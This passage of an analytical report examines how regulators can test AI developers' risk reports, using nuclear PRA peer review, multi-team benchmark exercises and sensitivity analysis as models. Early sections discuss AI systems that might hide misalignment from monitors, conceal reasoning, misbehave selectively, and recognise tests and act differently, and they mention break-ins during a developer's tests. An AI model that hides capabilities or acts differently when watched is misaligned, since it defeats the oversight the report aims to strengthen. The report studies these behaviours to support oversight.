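| 7. The list of pathways is sufficient | No, because nothing limits the harm from other pathways |
| 8. The risk from engineered misalignment is low | No, because this risk is added to the total |

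The pattern arises because the report multiplies some terms and adds others. A small term can offset a large one in a product, but a single large term is enough to make a sum too high.

Negating one claim at a time, like changing one number at a time, misses combined effects. The rating holds if either claim 2 or claim 5 is false, but not if both are. Both could realistically be false, because the break-ins during Anthropic's tests counted against both claims. Eight claims make only 28 pairs, so a reviewer has time to check them all.

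### The claim about covert capabilities

Claim 1 deserves the closest examination because so many of the other claims depend on it. This dependence dates back to at least April, when Anthropic wrote that it did not believe Mythos Preview's deception capabilities "rise to the level of invalidating our evidence".

A rough calculation shows how much the claim matters. Suppose a regulator begins with a 10% suspicion that an AI system has serious hidden misalignment, and that a harmless system would leave no worrying traces. If Claim 1 is true, monitoring has a 90% chance of finding traces of any such misalignment. If it is false, the chance is 10%. After a search that finds nothing, the regulator's suspicion should be:

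If Claim 1 is true: 0.10 × 0.10 / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90) = 1.1%
If Claim 1 is false: 0.10 × 0.90 / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90) = 9.1%

A regulator who gives Claim 1 an 80% chance of being true ends up with a suspicion of 2.8%, about 69% of which comes from the possibility that the claim is false. Better evidence for Claim 1 would therefore lower the risk estimate more than another clean search. The calculation treats the ability to hide and misalignment as independent. If they tend to occur together, the remaining suspicion should be higher.

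According to thezvi, Anthropic's evidence is that its AI systems did poorly on tests of four skills: reasoning without showing it, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and misbehaving only on selected occasions. These are sensible things to test. But an AI system with strong covert capabilities might recognise the tests and hide those capabilities, so a reviewer would expect poor results in either case. thezvi still thinks the claim that these capabilities are weak is probably true for now, and takes some reassurance from part of the evidence. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations the possibility that covert capabilities are stronger than it believes and that its AI systems recognise tests more often than it thinks.

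Later figures make that second limitation more important. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the company's results for Mythos 5.2, a newer AI system than those in the August report. Reviewers examined the system's internal processing during automated behaviour tests and judged that, in 43% of the transcripts, it treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The figures for three earlier systems were between 32% and 36%. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction. Without such an estimate, a regulator can't tell how much less weight to give the test results.

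An assumption hunter would also notice that Claim 1 is not enough, because somebody has to look at an AI system's traces even if the system can't hide them. Anthropic's July search missed one of the four break-ins, although the AI systems had not tried to conceal their traces. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, partly to disclose the incidents quickly. The argument therefore also needs the claim that Anthropic reads enough of the traces soon enough, and a regulator could ask for separate evidence of that.

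The best evidence for Claim 1 would come from tests whose results an AI system can't easily fake. The developer could train a copy of the system to carry out hidden tasks and then see whether the usual monitoring catches it. If even this copy can't complete the tasks undetected, lack of effort is a less likely explanation for the failure. The developer could also compare results between situations that the system recognises as tests and situations that it doesn't. A large difference would weaken the evidence for most of the other claims too.

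### What a stable result can prove

Jackson and colleagues suggest using sensitivity analysis as an internal measure of quality when nobody can compare a risk model with outcomes. If a large change in one parameter barely changes the result, errors in that parameter matter less. They also suggest checking whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the estimates. One way to rank the inputs is by Shapley values, a measure from game theory that averages an input's contribution over every possible order of adding the inputs.

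For example, suppose one expert on invoice fraud thinks the number of criminal groups could be five times its median, the number of attempts three times, and the other two inputs twice. Another expert thinks the number of groups could be four times its median, the chance of escaping a check three times, and the other two inputs twice. If the inputs are independent, the number of groups accounts for the largest share of the variance in the logarithm of the loss, 54% using the first expert's limits and 47% using the second's. The bank can therefore safely decide to study the groups first. But the second-largest share comes from the number of attempts for the first expert and the chance of escaping a check for the second, so the bank has little basis for choosing what to study next.

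A stable ranking can still be wrong if the experts share a mistake. In a model that multiplies its inputs, the ranking depends entirely on how wide the ranges are. If overconfident experts all put the 95th percentile for the chance of escaping a check at only 1.2 times the median, while the other inputs keep their threefold ranges, that input's share of the variance falls from 25% to about 1%. The parameter that people understand least would then look the least important. This is a particular danger with AI panels, whose ranges were often much too narrow when Lorenz and Fritz tested them. A regulator should check the ranges with seed questions before relying on the ranking.

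Sensitivity analysis also cannot reveal a scenario that the model leaves out. It measures how much a parameter affects the model's result, which may differ from how much it matters in the world. The safety model for Yucca Mountain, a proposed American store for nuclear waste, combined 286 smaller models. It assumed that water seeped through the rock at between 0.02 and 1 millimetre a year. An analyst could have tried every value in that range and obtained a stable result. Researchers then found chlorine-36 from atmospheric nuclear tests at the depth of the planned store, so some water had travelled down at around three metres a year, at least 3,000 times faster than the model allowed. The model had treated the rock as uniform, but the water had probably run through cracks.

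## Giving several teams the same risk to estimate

Sensitivity analysis can only vary what a risk model's authors put into it. To learn how much an estimate depends on who built the model, a regulator can give several independent teams the same case and compare their answers. Risk analysts call this a benchmark exercise, which is unrelated to the benchmarks that test AI systems. Because every team gets the same case, differences in the case can't explain wide disagreement between their answers.

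The organiser first writes a common description of the risk and shares its answer to any team's question with all the teams. The teams then work separately, with their own methods and data. After comparing the results, the organiser specifies the assumptions that the teams had understood differently and asks them to calculate again. Any spread in the estimates that disappears in this second round came from unclear instructions or missing facts. The rest comes from the teams' methods, data and judgment.

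### Human error at nuclear plants

In the 1980s, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in Ispra, Italy, ran a series of exercises in which several teams analysed the same nuclear power risk. Poucet (1991), in *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development*, summarises four, which covered system reliability, failures with a common cause, human reliability, and whole accident sequences. In the common-cause exercise, ten teams studied the backup water supply of the Grohnde reactor in Germany, according to *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987). *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports that in an early exercise on system reliability, the error ranges individual teams gave were much narrower than the differences between the teams. Someone who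 read only one team's report could therefore have underestimated the uncertainty.

Human reliability analysis estimates how likely people are to make a mistake in a given task. Fifteen teams from eleven countries took part in the Ispra exercise on this kind of analysis (Poucet, 1988, *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability*). One of their tasks was to estimate the chance of errors during routine tests of a German reactor's water supply. *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) describes three rounds, each giving the teams less freedom than the one before.

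In the first round, the teams divided the work into such different steps that nobody could compare the results. In the second round, the organisers named two errors and two methods, but the estimates still varied widely. In the third, they supplied the whole analysis of a single error, failing to notice that a valve had not closed, and asked only for its probability. The estimates then varied less, but still considerably. Even teams using the same method took their error rates from different tables, or from different rows of the same table.

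The exercise could not show which team was closest to the truth, because nobody compared the estimates with the performance of real operators. *Conclusions on Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Methods*, by Forester, Dang and colleagues, describes a later study at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway that made that comparison. Fourteen licensed crews handled two kinds of accident, each in a simple and a complicated version, in a control-room simulator. Thirteen teams received the same information and predicted how likely crews were to fail at 13 actions, and why.

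Several teams underestimated the chance of failure because their methods let them assume that a crew following the right procedure had nothing left to diagnose. A method meant to be cautious was too optimistic in some cases. Teams that worked out in detail how a crew might go wrong gave better accounts of what could happen, but their probabilities were not always more accurate. One team's estimates mostly didn't match the crews' performance in the first kind of accident. After seeing those results, the team adjusted its analysis, and its estimates for the second kind were very close.

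Fourteen crews are too few to test small probabilities. Even if none of them fails, the true chance of failure could be as high as 19%. The organisers therefore also ranked the actions by difficulty and counted near misses as well as failures. It was also often hard to tell whether an error came from the method or the analyst, because only one method had two teams using it. A follow-up study in the United States had at least two teams use each method.

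### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

The best published numbers come from the ASSURANCE project (1998 to 2001). Seven European teams analysed the same ammonia store, which had a large refrigerated tank, ten pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and connections for ships and trucks. The teams visited the plant together once and shared the answers to their questions. All seven identified the most important hazards, but their detailed lists of scenarios differed substantially.

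Six teams then estimated how often particular accidents would happen. The table divides the highest estimate for each accident by the lowest.

| Accident | First round | After harmonising |
|---|---|---|
| A 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| A 4-inch distribution pipe breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| The connection to a ship breaks | 1,400 | 615 |
| The connection to a truck breaks | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| A truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

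Much of the disagreement about pipes had simple causes. For the 10-inch pipe, one team counted 10 metres of pipe and others counted 800 or 900, and their figures for use ranged from 20 hours a year to continuous. Once the organisers fixed the length at 10 metres and the use at 8,000 hours a year, the estimates came within a factor of six of one another.

Harmonising did little to narrow the range of estimates for the truck connection because one team's estimate was far above the rest. That team had included accidental movement of the truck, a defective seal and a badly made connection. There were no general failure data for these causes, so it had to guess. Lauridsen and colleagues call the result exceptionally pessimistic and note that the range would be much narrower without it. But a regulator who dropped the estimate might lose the only one that gave those causes serious weight. Lauridsen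 and colleagues name the truck connection as the one exception to the general improvement, although their figures show that the spread for the bursting truck tank grew about twentyfold. One team had raised its estimate for the tank from 7 in a billion to 5 in a million.

Definitions also affected the teams' estimates of the consequences. Some teams took the "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that the whole tank vanished and released everything at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank broke but the concrete wall around it held, and one assumed that 40% of the roof broke. For another scenario, in which a pressurised tank burst, estimates of the distance at which ammonia could still kill 1% of people ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres. A town planner relying on one team could therefore have drawn a safety zone almost seven times as wide as a planner relying on another.

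The seventh team counted how many independent failures each accident required, instead of giving frequencies. It ranked a bursting truck tank among the most likely accidents because that required only one or two failures. The other teams had generally ranked it among the least likely. The seventh team ranked it higher because its count ignored how likely each failure was. An AI developer that lists four safeguards without estimating how often each fails has the same problem.

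### Identical portfolios for banks

Bank supervisors regularly run benchmark exercises, in which every bank estimates the risk of the same invented portfolio. When two banks report different risks for their own portfolios, each can reply that its customers or trades are different. Supervisors can rule out this explanation when the portfolio is the same.

In January 2013, the Basel Committee published the results of such a test of market-risk models at 15 banks. For one diversified portfolio, the banks' capital requirements ranged from about €13 million to €34 million, partly because supervisors had imposed different multipliers on the banks. In a second study that year, 32 banks assessed loans to the same governments, banks and companies. They largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed on how risky they were. The Committee calculated that these differences could move a bank's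 capital ratio from 10% to as low as 8% or as high as 12%.

European Union law has since made such comparisons routine. The European Banking Authority (EBA) defines common portfolios, collects the banks' results each year and calculates benchmark values. Supervisors must investigate a bank whose results differ greatly from its peers'. They must take corrective action if the bank's approach clearly underestimates the capital it needs and differences in the underlying risks don't explain this.

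The law also bars supervisors from using this action to push banks towards one preferred method or encourage herd behaviour. If every bank that was far from the average had to move closer to it, the spread of results would shrink each year without any model becoming more accurate. The supervisors' task is to find out why a result is unusual, especially if it is low.

### What agreement proves

If the teams' estimates differ widely, at least some of them must be wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because teams can share data, training and blind spots. In the ASSURANCE project, two of the six teams estimated exactly the same frequency for a broken ship connection, 4.8 in 10,000 a year. Both had multiplied eight ship visits by a failure rate of 6 in 100,000 per visit, so their two estimates together are little more evidence than one alone. Boring and colleagues explain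 that the two main methods in the Ispra human-reliability exercise agreed partly because some teams had used one to calibrate the other.

Shared errors also limit what a regulator gains by adding teams. Suppose each team's estimate is typically wrong by a factor of ten, and half the variance of the error, on a logarithmic scale, is common to all of them. The average of six teams' estimates on that scale would still typically be wrong by a factor of about six, and adding more teams would never bring that factor below five. The differences between the estimates would reflect only the half of the variance that the teams don't share. A regulator should therefore treat the spread of the estimates as a minimum for the uncertainty.

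Jackson and colleagues nevertheless recommend keeping an ensemble of risk models built on different assumptions. If the models agree, the regulator can be more confident in the result, and if they disagree, the regulator learns which assumptions matter most. They cite weather forecasting, where Bayesian model averaging gives more weight to models that have predicted well. Models of AI catastrophes have no comparable record of predictions, so a regulator would have little basis for setting the weights.

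The combined estimate can depend heavily on whether the regulator uses the mean or the median. After harmonisation, the six estimates for the broken ship connection had a mean of about 1 in 430 a year and a median of about 1 in 2,100, because the two highest estimates dominate the mean but hardly affect the median. A regulator who plans to combine estimates should choose the method before seeing them, and publish the individual estimates alongside the combined one.

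For some decisions, the teams only need to agree on the ranking. After the second ASSURANCE round, all six put the ship connection first among the accidents they had quantified, although their estimates of its frequency differed by a factor of 615. The plant's owner could reasonably start with that connection. Jackson and colleagues similarly consider it a good sign when risk models rank the same safeguards as most effective, even if their damage estimates differ.

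But a ranking can be wrong even when the overall estimate is about right. Boring and colleagues describe an experiment by Zimolong in which 48 people ran a simulated factory under 12 sets of conditions. They made errors 2.9% of the time. One method had predicted 3.7% and another 1.6%, which are good estimates by the standards of this field. Yet expert judges were poor at ranking the 12 sets of conditions by difficulty, and their ranking had a correlation of only 0.38 with the actual one. They also expected workload to matter most, when motivation and the amount of information mattered more, so a manager who trusted them would have started with the wrong improvement.

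Widely spread estimates can still settle a decision if they all fall on the same side of a limit. The ASSURANCE organisers had invented an unusually dense population around the plant. For accidents with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, the teams' estimates ranged from 20 to 2,000 people affected, while the Dutch limit would have been 10, so all the teams that made the calculation found the risk too high. If the limit had been 200, the choice of team would have decided whether the plant passed.

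### A common scenario for AI developers

SaferAI's human and AI panels are a small example from AI risk modelling. Their estimates of the added risk from ransomware sometimes differed more than tenfold. Much as in the third Ispra round, both panels received a finished model structure and only had to supply numbers, so the test left out any differences that would have come from building the model. Jackson and colleagues compare the assumptions of SaferAI's approach with those of a separate one based on Bayesian networks, but they don't report results from running both on the same case.

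A regulator could organise a fuller exercise by sending the same package to every large developer and to an independent team. For a ransomware scenario, it might contain the following:

| Part of the package | What it would specify |
|---|---|
| Scenario | The attackers' skill, the type of company they target, and where the attack begins and ends |
| AI system | Its test results, the tools it can use, and which safeguards are on |
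| Definitions | What counts as an attempt, a success and a loss, and over what period |
| Baseline | What the teams should assume about attacks without AI |
| Answers | A best estimate and range for each parameter, the total risk, and a ranking of safeguards |

Jackson and colleagues warn that results from risk models with different structures are hard to compare. Each team could build its own model, but all teams would have to report some of the same quantities, such as successful attacks per year with and without AI, so that their results could be compared.

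Before sending the package, the regulator should describe only the AI system and ask each team to list the ways it could cause serious harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most organisations don't systematically list how people could misuse their AI systems. The exercise would miss this weakness if the regulator supplied the scenario at the start. The teams would then estimate the common scenario separately and submit sealed answers. The regulator would publish a comparison, clear up misunderstandings and run a second round. It should keep the first answers on record, because a team that moves towards the others may have learned something or may only be copying them.

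The regulator could adopt Halden's main improvement by withholding some results from the teams. If the package described a simulated company network but left out how often the AI system had broken into it, the teams would have to predict the success rate. The regulator could then check at least one part of each team's model against the actual rate.

Cyberattacks are the best risk to start with, because teams can describe the stages of an attack in the shared vocabulary of MITRE ATT&CK and there is some historical data for the baseline. Jackson and colleagues note that no equivalent vocabulary exists for biological weapons or loss of control. The regulator would also have to restrict a biological scenario to vetted staff or describe its stages only in general terms.

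Misalignment risk is harder to give to several teams, because it depends on each developer's monitoring and internal use of its AI systems. The regulator could invent a company, describe its safeguards and test results, and ask every developer to rate the risk. If one developer called it "very low" and another "medium", their published ratings would not be comparable. Each developer should also say what probability and amount of harm its rating means, because the ammonia teams understood even "likely event" differently.

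The teams would all need detailed test results for the same AI system, and a developer would not want competitors to see the results for its newest system. Using an open-weight system, which anyone can download and run, would avoid most of this problem. The regulator could test it once and give every team the same results. The system could be a few months old, because the aim is to compare the teams. Developers would still have to show the regulator their methods, parameter values and sources.

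When one team's estimate is much lower than the others, the regulator can look for the parameters that cause the difference. Suppose six teams receive the invoice-fraud case. Five estimate annual losses with AI at between $18 million and $40 million, and the sixth, a developer, estimates $4.8 million. The regulator first checks for misread definitions and arithmetic errors. It then replaces the developer's parameters one at a time with the median of the other teams' values. Changing the number of criminal groups makes no difference, but raising the chance that a payment escapes a check from 0.04 to 0.2 brings the estimate to $24 million. The disagreement is therefore about that probability, and the regulator can ask for the evidence behind it.

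The developer may have good evidence for its lower estimate, such as a trial in which accountants caught nearly all the forged invoices, in which case the other teams should consider lowering theirs. If it has no such evidence, the regulator can use the higher value wherever the developer's risk report relies on the same assumption, and check whether the report's conclusion still holds. The developer should not have to adopt the others' figure merely because it is more common. If the regulator automatically penalized low estimates, developers would learn to guess the average, and the exercise would lose much of its value.

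Repeatedly giving the lowest estimate is more suspicious than doing so once. If six teams were equally likely to give the lowest estimate in each of eight unrelated cases, the chance that a particular team would be lowest five or more times is about 0.5%. The chance that this would happen to any of the six is about 3%. Such a record would justify a closer look at all of that developer's estimates, including those that seemed reasonable on their own.

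A developer could also answer the common case carefully but use more favourable assumptions in its own risk report. The regulator should therefore compare the two sets of parameters. If the developer assumed in the exercise that monitoring catches 70% of attacks but claims 95% for its own AI system, it should be able to identify the better monitoring that explains the difference.

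## Peer review of nuclear risk assessments

At American nuclear plants, one team builds the risk model and engineers from elsewhere compare it with a written standard. Hiring several teams to analyse every reactor would cost too much. Peer review needs no accident data, which makes it attractive for AI, but its quality depends on the standard and the people who apply it.

### From a broken generator to a core damage frequency

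A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) begins with initiating events, which disturb a plant's normal operation. Suppose a plant loses grid power once every 25 years, or 0.04 times a year. An event tree maps what could happen next and branches wherever a safety system might work or fail. The plant has two diesel generators. If both fail, a steam-driven pump can cool the core for some hours, which gives operators more time to restore power.

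An analyst uses a fault tree to find the probability for a branch by working back from a failure to its causes. Each of the two generators might fail to start (0.5%), break down while running (1%) or be out for repair (0.5%). Any one of these leaves the plant without that generator, so the analyst adds the probabilities and gets about 2%. The plant loses all power only if both generators fail, so an analyst who treats the failures as independent multiplies 0.02 by 0.02 and gets 0.0004.

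But dirty fuel could stop both generators at once. If 5% of each generator's failures come from such a common cause, the chance of losing both is more than three times as high:

0.019² + 0.001 = 0.00136

Multiplying this by 0.04 gives about 54 total losses of power per million years. The event tree then splits them:

| Steam-driven pump | Chance | Chance that power returns too late | Core damage per million years |
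|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 0.95 | 0.10 | 5.17 |
| Fails | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.36 |
| Total | | | 6.53 |

A real PRA repeats this for every initiating event and adds up the results to get the core damage frequency. A Level 1 PRA stops there, while a Level 2 PRA also estimates how often radioactive material would escape, and in particular how often a large release would happen before emergency measures could protect people nearby.

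### The first study and its critics

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, used these methods to estimate one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. Not everyone at the Atomic Energy Commission, which started the study, thought the agency was ready to do it. ANS's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes one official, Stephen Hanauer: "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

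The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was so hard to follow that most people read only the executive summary, which is written partly as questions and answers. One question is whether a nuclear plant can explode like an atom bomb. Critics attacked the study's calculations, and in 1977 the NRC asked the physicist Harold Lewis and six colleagues with a wide range of views on nuclear safety to review it.

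*Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), the result of a year's review, approved of the method and recommended that the NRC use it more. The group could not tell whether the study's estimate of core melt risk was too high or too low, because the study contained errors in both directions. For example, it handled common causes of failure badly, which made the risk look too low, but it gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident, which made the risk look too high. The group was certain only that the error bounds were too narrow, and could not say by how much.

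They also doubted the study's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. They blamed poor peer review for some of the faults. According to an NRC summary of their report, the study's staff had sometimes ignored or evaded good criticism.

The industry had its own reviews of the study. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* agreed that the error bounds were too narrow, by a factor of 13, but argued that the estimated risk was probably 12 times too high and could not be more than four times too low. The limit of four was overconfident, because the NRC's later analysis of near misses, though crude, implied a rate in the 1970s about fifty times the study's estimate.

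The NRC accepted the Lewis findings and told its staff to be careful with PRA. According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a future head of its reactor office thought this "had a chilling effect on the staff". The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later, when a valve stuck open and operators misread the small loss of coolant that followed. The study that Lewis and colleagues had reviewed gave unreliable totals, but it correctly identified small leaks and human error as important dangers. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was not giving these dangers enough attention.

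### A standard for risk models

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a standard for PRAs only in 2002, 27 years after the Reactor Safety Study. ASME now maintains it with the American Nuclear Society (ANS). The standard specifies what a PRA must contain, but analysts choose how to do the work.

For a Level 1 PRA, the standard divides the work into technical elements. Analysts have to identify initiating events, decide what each safety system must achieve, trace the accident sequences, model the systems, estimate the parameters, assess human error and calculate the result. Each element has a few high-level requirements and many detailed ones, and reviewers grade each detailed requirement separately. Where a requirement allows for different levels of rigour, the standard defines up to three "capability categories". These examples come from the version that the NRC tried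 out in 2004:

| Subject | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperatures and pressures in an accident | Calculations for a general class of plants | Realistic calculations from similar plants | Realistic calculations for this plant |
| Common causes of failure | One factor for the share of failures that are common | A more detailed model for the important failures | A more detailed model throughout |
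| Core damage frequency | A single best estimate | A mean that allows for shared uncertainty between inputs | A mean calculated from the full range of every input |

The invented plant's 5% factor for common causes would earn only Category I, and the NRC generally looks for Category II. The regulator can also use the grades to see which parts of a PRA are weak.

The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's policy organisation, writes the instructions for reviewers. Its first guide was NEI 00-02. NEI's *Industry PRA Peer Review Process Guidelines* (2006) added a way for plants to compare their older reviews with the new standard. NEI 05-04 then covered reviews against the standard itself, and separate guides covered fires and external hazards such as earthquakes. NEI 17-07 combined these guides, and the NRC endorsed its 2019 version.

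### A week at the plant

A December 2018 draft of NEI 17-07, which Anderson (2018) sent to the NRC, describes a review step by step. The plant's owner first grades its own PRA against every requirement and notes which document supports each grade. This lets the owner fix known faults and helps the reviewers find the relevant material in thousands of pages.

A full review normally needs five to eight people. The leader should have at least ten years of experience with nuclear PRAs. The other members should have at least five years in nuclear power or PRA, and should have helped to build or manage a PRA of the same kind. People who worked on the PRA under review can't take part, but staff from the owner's other plants and the owner's current contractors can. The owner approves every member.

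The reviewers spend about a week reading and then a week at the plant, where they question the modellers, walk through the most important rooms and ask for extra calculations. In a review of a fire PRA, for example, they may check that the sprinklers and cables are in the locations used in the model. Two or three people study each element, but the whole team sets the grades by consensus, and any member who disagrees can record a dissent. The team presents its results on the last day and later sends the owner a draft report for comment.

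NRC staff wrote many objections in the margins of this draft. They disagreed with its description of a review as a sampling exercise and insisted that reviewers had to examine every requirement. They also objected to a rule that let a trainee observer become a reviewer during the week if the observer turned out to be qualified. In response to the hope that reviews would gradually become more consistent, one staff member wrote that after almost 20 years the industry was "perhaps doing something fundamentally wrong". The comments show that the regulator read the reviewers' instructions as critically as it would read a risk model, although some of them don't apply to the final version because NEI revised the guide before the NRC endorsed it.

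### From a finding to its closure

Reviewers record each problem as a "fact and observation". A "finding" is a fault the owner needs to fix for the PRA to be technically adequate, while a "suggestion" is optional. A full review can produce dozens of findings.

Suppose the invented plant's analysts had treated the two generators as independent. The reviewers would cite the requirement on common causes, explain that the model leaves out common-cause failures, and issue a finding. The owner would then add the 5% factor, which raises the estimated core damage frequency from 1.9 to 6.5 per million years, and record the change. Correcting an input in an existing method would count as maintenance, but bringing in a new method would probably count as an upgrade, and a second team would have to review that part of the PRA.

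For years there was no agreed way to close a finding. A working-group paper, NRC (2014), observed that the guidance covered how to use reviews in an application but not how to close their findings. An owner might have to explain the same finding again in each new application. The written explanations were often poor. In slides for plant owners, the NRC warned that its staff generally had to ask for more information when the record of a finding didn't show that the requirement was met.

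Since 2017, an independent team has been able to examine the owner's corrections and formally close findings. The NRC can also make closure a condition of a licence, which is stronger than a promise to keep improving the model. In October 2018, it allowed Exelon to use a PRA to sort equipment at one of its plants by importance for safety, so that less important equipment could have lighter requirements. The licence condition required Exelon to deal with every issue on an attached list before it started. If a correction counted as an upgrade, Exelon also had to get it reviewed and resolve any new findings.

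### What the regulator does with the review

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission rarely repeats the whole peer review. Its Regulatory Guide 1.200, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), lets staff skip an in-depth review if the probabilistic risk assessment meets the endorsed standard and has passed an acceptable peer review. They can then concentrate on the main assumptions and the areas that concerned the peer reviewers. Staff may still look more closely at unusual applications and new methods.

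Regulatory Guide 1.174 explains how to use risk estimates when an owner wants to change its plant. An increase in core damage frequency of less than 1 per million reactor-years counts as very small. An increase of 1 to 10 per million is normally acceptable only if the plant's total is below 100 per million, and the NRC would not normally consider an increase above 10. The staff also consider engineering arguments, such as whether enough independent barriers remain.

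Suppose the operator of the invented plant wants to test the generators less often, which would raise each one's chance of failure from 2% to 3%. The estimated core damage frequency would rise by 4.6 per million years with the common-cause factor included, and by 2.4 without it. Omitting the factor would hide almost half of the increase, but both figures fall in the same band. A finding can therefore matter a lot for a plant's total risk and still not change a particular decision.

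Many decisions now depend on PRAs. Under one programme, plants can temporarily extend the repair time allowed for some equipment to as long as 30 days if a real-time risk calculation supports it. By the NRC's count, it has approved 62 of 71 applications for individual reactors and is still reviewing the other nine.

The rules around these models are changing. In May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. In March 2026, the NRC (2026) announced leaner, more risk-focused inspections, which it said would preserve strong independent oversight. In June, the NRC (2026) issued a guide that it describes as a risk-informed alternative to the usual criteria for evaluating changes to a plant. A proposed rule on licensing, oversight and siting would go further in the same direction. The NRC's independent advisory committee, the ACRS, supported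 the rule in general terms and gave detailed comments. Its chair said at a meeting that the committee now concentrates on the work the law requires of it.

Regulatory Guide 1.200 has not changed since 2020. But if plants use PRAs for more decisions while inspectors and advisers do less, others are less likely to catch an error that peer reviewers miss.

### Five reviews repeated

The NRC once tested how well the reviews worked. Tschiltz (2005), in *Results of the Regulatory Guide (RG) 1.200 Implementation Pilot Program*, reports that a team of NRC staff and contractors spent a week at each of five plants and graded their PRAs without first looking at the earlier grades. The team found only a few problems that the plants didn't already know about, and the NRC concluded that peer review was effective.

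This is decent evidence that reviewers catch what their profession knows to look for. But the report has a 17-page list of requirements that most plants failed or that people graded inconsistently. Some entries were only gaps in the paperwork, and the NRC team might have withdrawn others if it had stayed longer than a week, but three are more serious.

None of the five plants had identified the main uncertainties in its model. Only one had assessed their effect, and it did so only at the lowest grade. Twenty-six years before the test began, the Lewis group had criticised the Reactor Safety Study for understating uncertainty.

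The plants had also looked only briefly, if at all, for working practices that could disable several backup systems at once, such as one crew calibrating all the instruments with the same faulty tool. These shared errors usually matter more than separate ones.

At every site with more than one reactor, the NRC team found that the PRA left out at least one event that could affect several reactors together. At three sites the team couldn't tell how the PRA dealt with such events, although the plant's review or self-assessment had marked the requirement as met.

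The test covered only accidents that start inside a plant running at full power, and it left out fires, earthquakes and storms. The NRC team also used the same standard as the original reviewers, so it was unlikely to notice anything the standard omitted.

### Fukushima's flood hazard

In March 2011, an earthquake cut off grid power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the backup diesel generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site, where the ground around the damaged reactors was 10 metres above sea level. The water disabled most of the generators and the electrical equipment that distributed their power, and three reactors melted down.

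The plant's owner, TEPCO, had designed its defences for a much lower wave. In 2002 it used a method from Japan's society of civil engineers to calculate a maximum of 5.7 metres. In 2008 its engineers tried an assumption from a government earthquake panel and got 15.7 metres. Managers doubted the assumption and asked the society to study it further. TEPCO had not built new defences when the tsunami came.

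Even a flawless fault tree for the generators could have missed this accident, because a single flood made them fail together, rather than separately for ordinary reasons. The accident also damaged several reactors at one site, the kind of event that American PRAs had handled poorly in the NRC's test.

A peer review team with a tsunami expert and access to TEPCO's papers could have found the 15.7-metre calculation and asked why the plant was not using it. A review limited to accidents that start inside the plant would not have helped, since the tsunami would have been out of scope. The American standard has covered external hazards since 2009, and NEI (2012) published a guide for reviewing them the year after the accident. Regulatory Guide 1.200 now has a long list of hazards for analysts to consider, and they must justify any they leave out.

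A peer review might also have accepted the lower figure of 5.7 metres, because it came from the profession's own recommended method. Reviewers who check models against accepted practice tend to approve those that follow it. Peer review is good at finding analysts who fall short of their profession's standard, but it is much weaker at finding errors that the whole profession shares, unless the review team includes an outsider. In this case the outsider could have been an earthquake scientist.

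### Reviewers from the same industry

The reviewers' independence is open to criticism because most of them work for power companies or their contractors. The plant's owner approves the team, and someone who reviews another plant's assessment one year may have their own reviewed the next. In the NRC's test, at least one plant had used reviewers who also did work for it before or after the review. The plant replied that nobody had reviewed their own work, but Tschiltz still saw a potential conflict of interest for the organisations involved.

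The NRC also recorded that questions about reviewers' qualifications came up after some reviews were complete, despite clear written criteria. In a margin comment on the 2018 draft guide, NRC staff said that on the few occasions when someone questioned a reviewer's qualifications, résumés had changed afterwards.

The industry's best defence of reviewing its own risk assessments is that few other people can do the job. NEI acknowledges in its draft that absolute independence is hard to combine with enough expertise. Someone who has built a PRA knows where analysts take shortcuts, while an outsider might spend the whole week learning to read the model. It is also in power companies' own interest to find each other's mistakes, because an accident at one plant can lead to new rules or closures for all of them. The NRC's team, which didn't work for the industry, found little that the earlier reviews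 and self-assessments had missed.

These are good reasons to let industry engineers do most of the reviewing, but not to let the owner choose the reviewers. A regulator could pick the team from a list of qualified people, add one or two outsiders and repeat a few reviews each year with its own staff. The NRC's five repeat reviews are still the most persuasive evidence for the system, and each took only a week at the plant.

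### What AI lacks

AI reviewers would have no agreed standard. The nuclear standard came after decades of work on a fairly small family of designs, and even that experience doesn't carry over easily to other designs. The NRC has a separate guide for reactors that aren't cooled by ordinary water, first issued in 2022 for a two-year trial. That text, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026), was still for trial use in August 2026.

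A reactor also has a fixed design, so an analyst can list its pumps and a reviewer can walk through the building to check that they exist. An AI system that can write software and use the internet has no comparable list of ways to cause harm, so a reviewer could never confirm that the scenarios are complete. This is partly a difference of degree, because Lewis and colleagues thought that no event tree could be mathematically complete either. They wanted analysts to show with reasonable assurance that they had left out only small contributions, which is much harder to do for AI.

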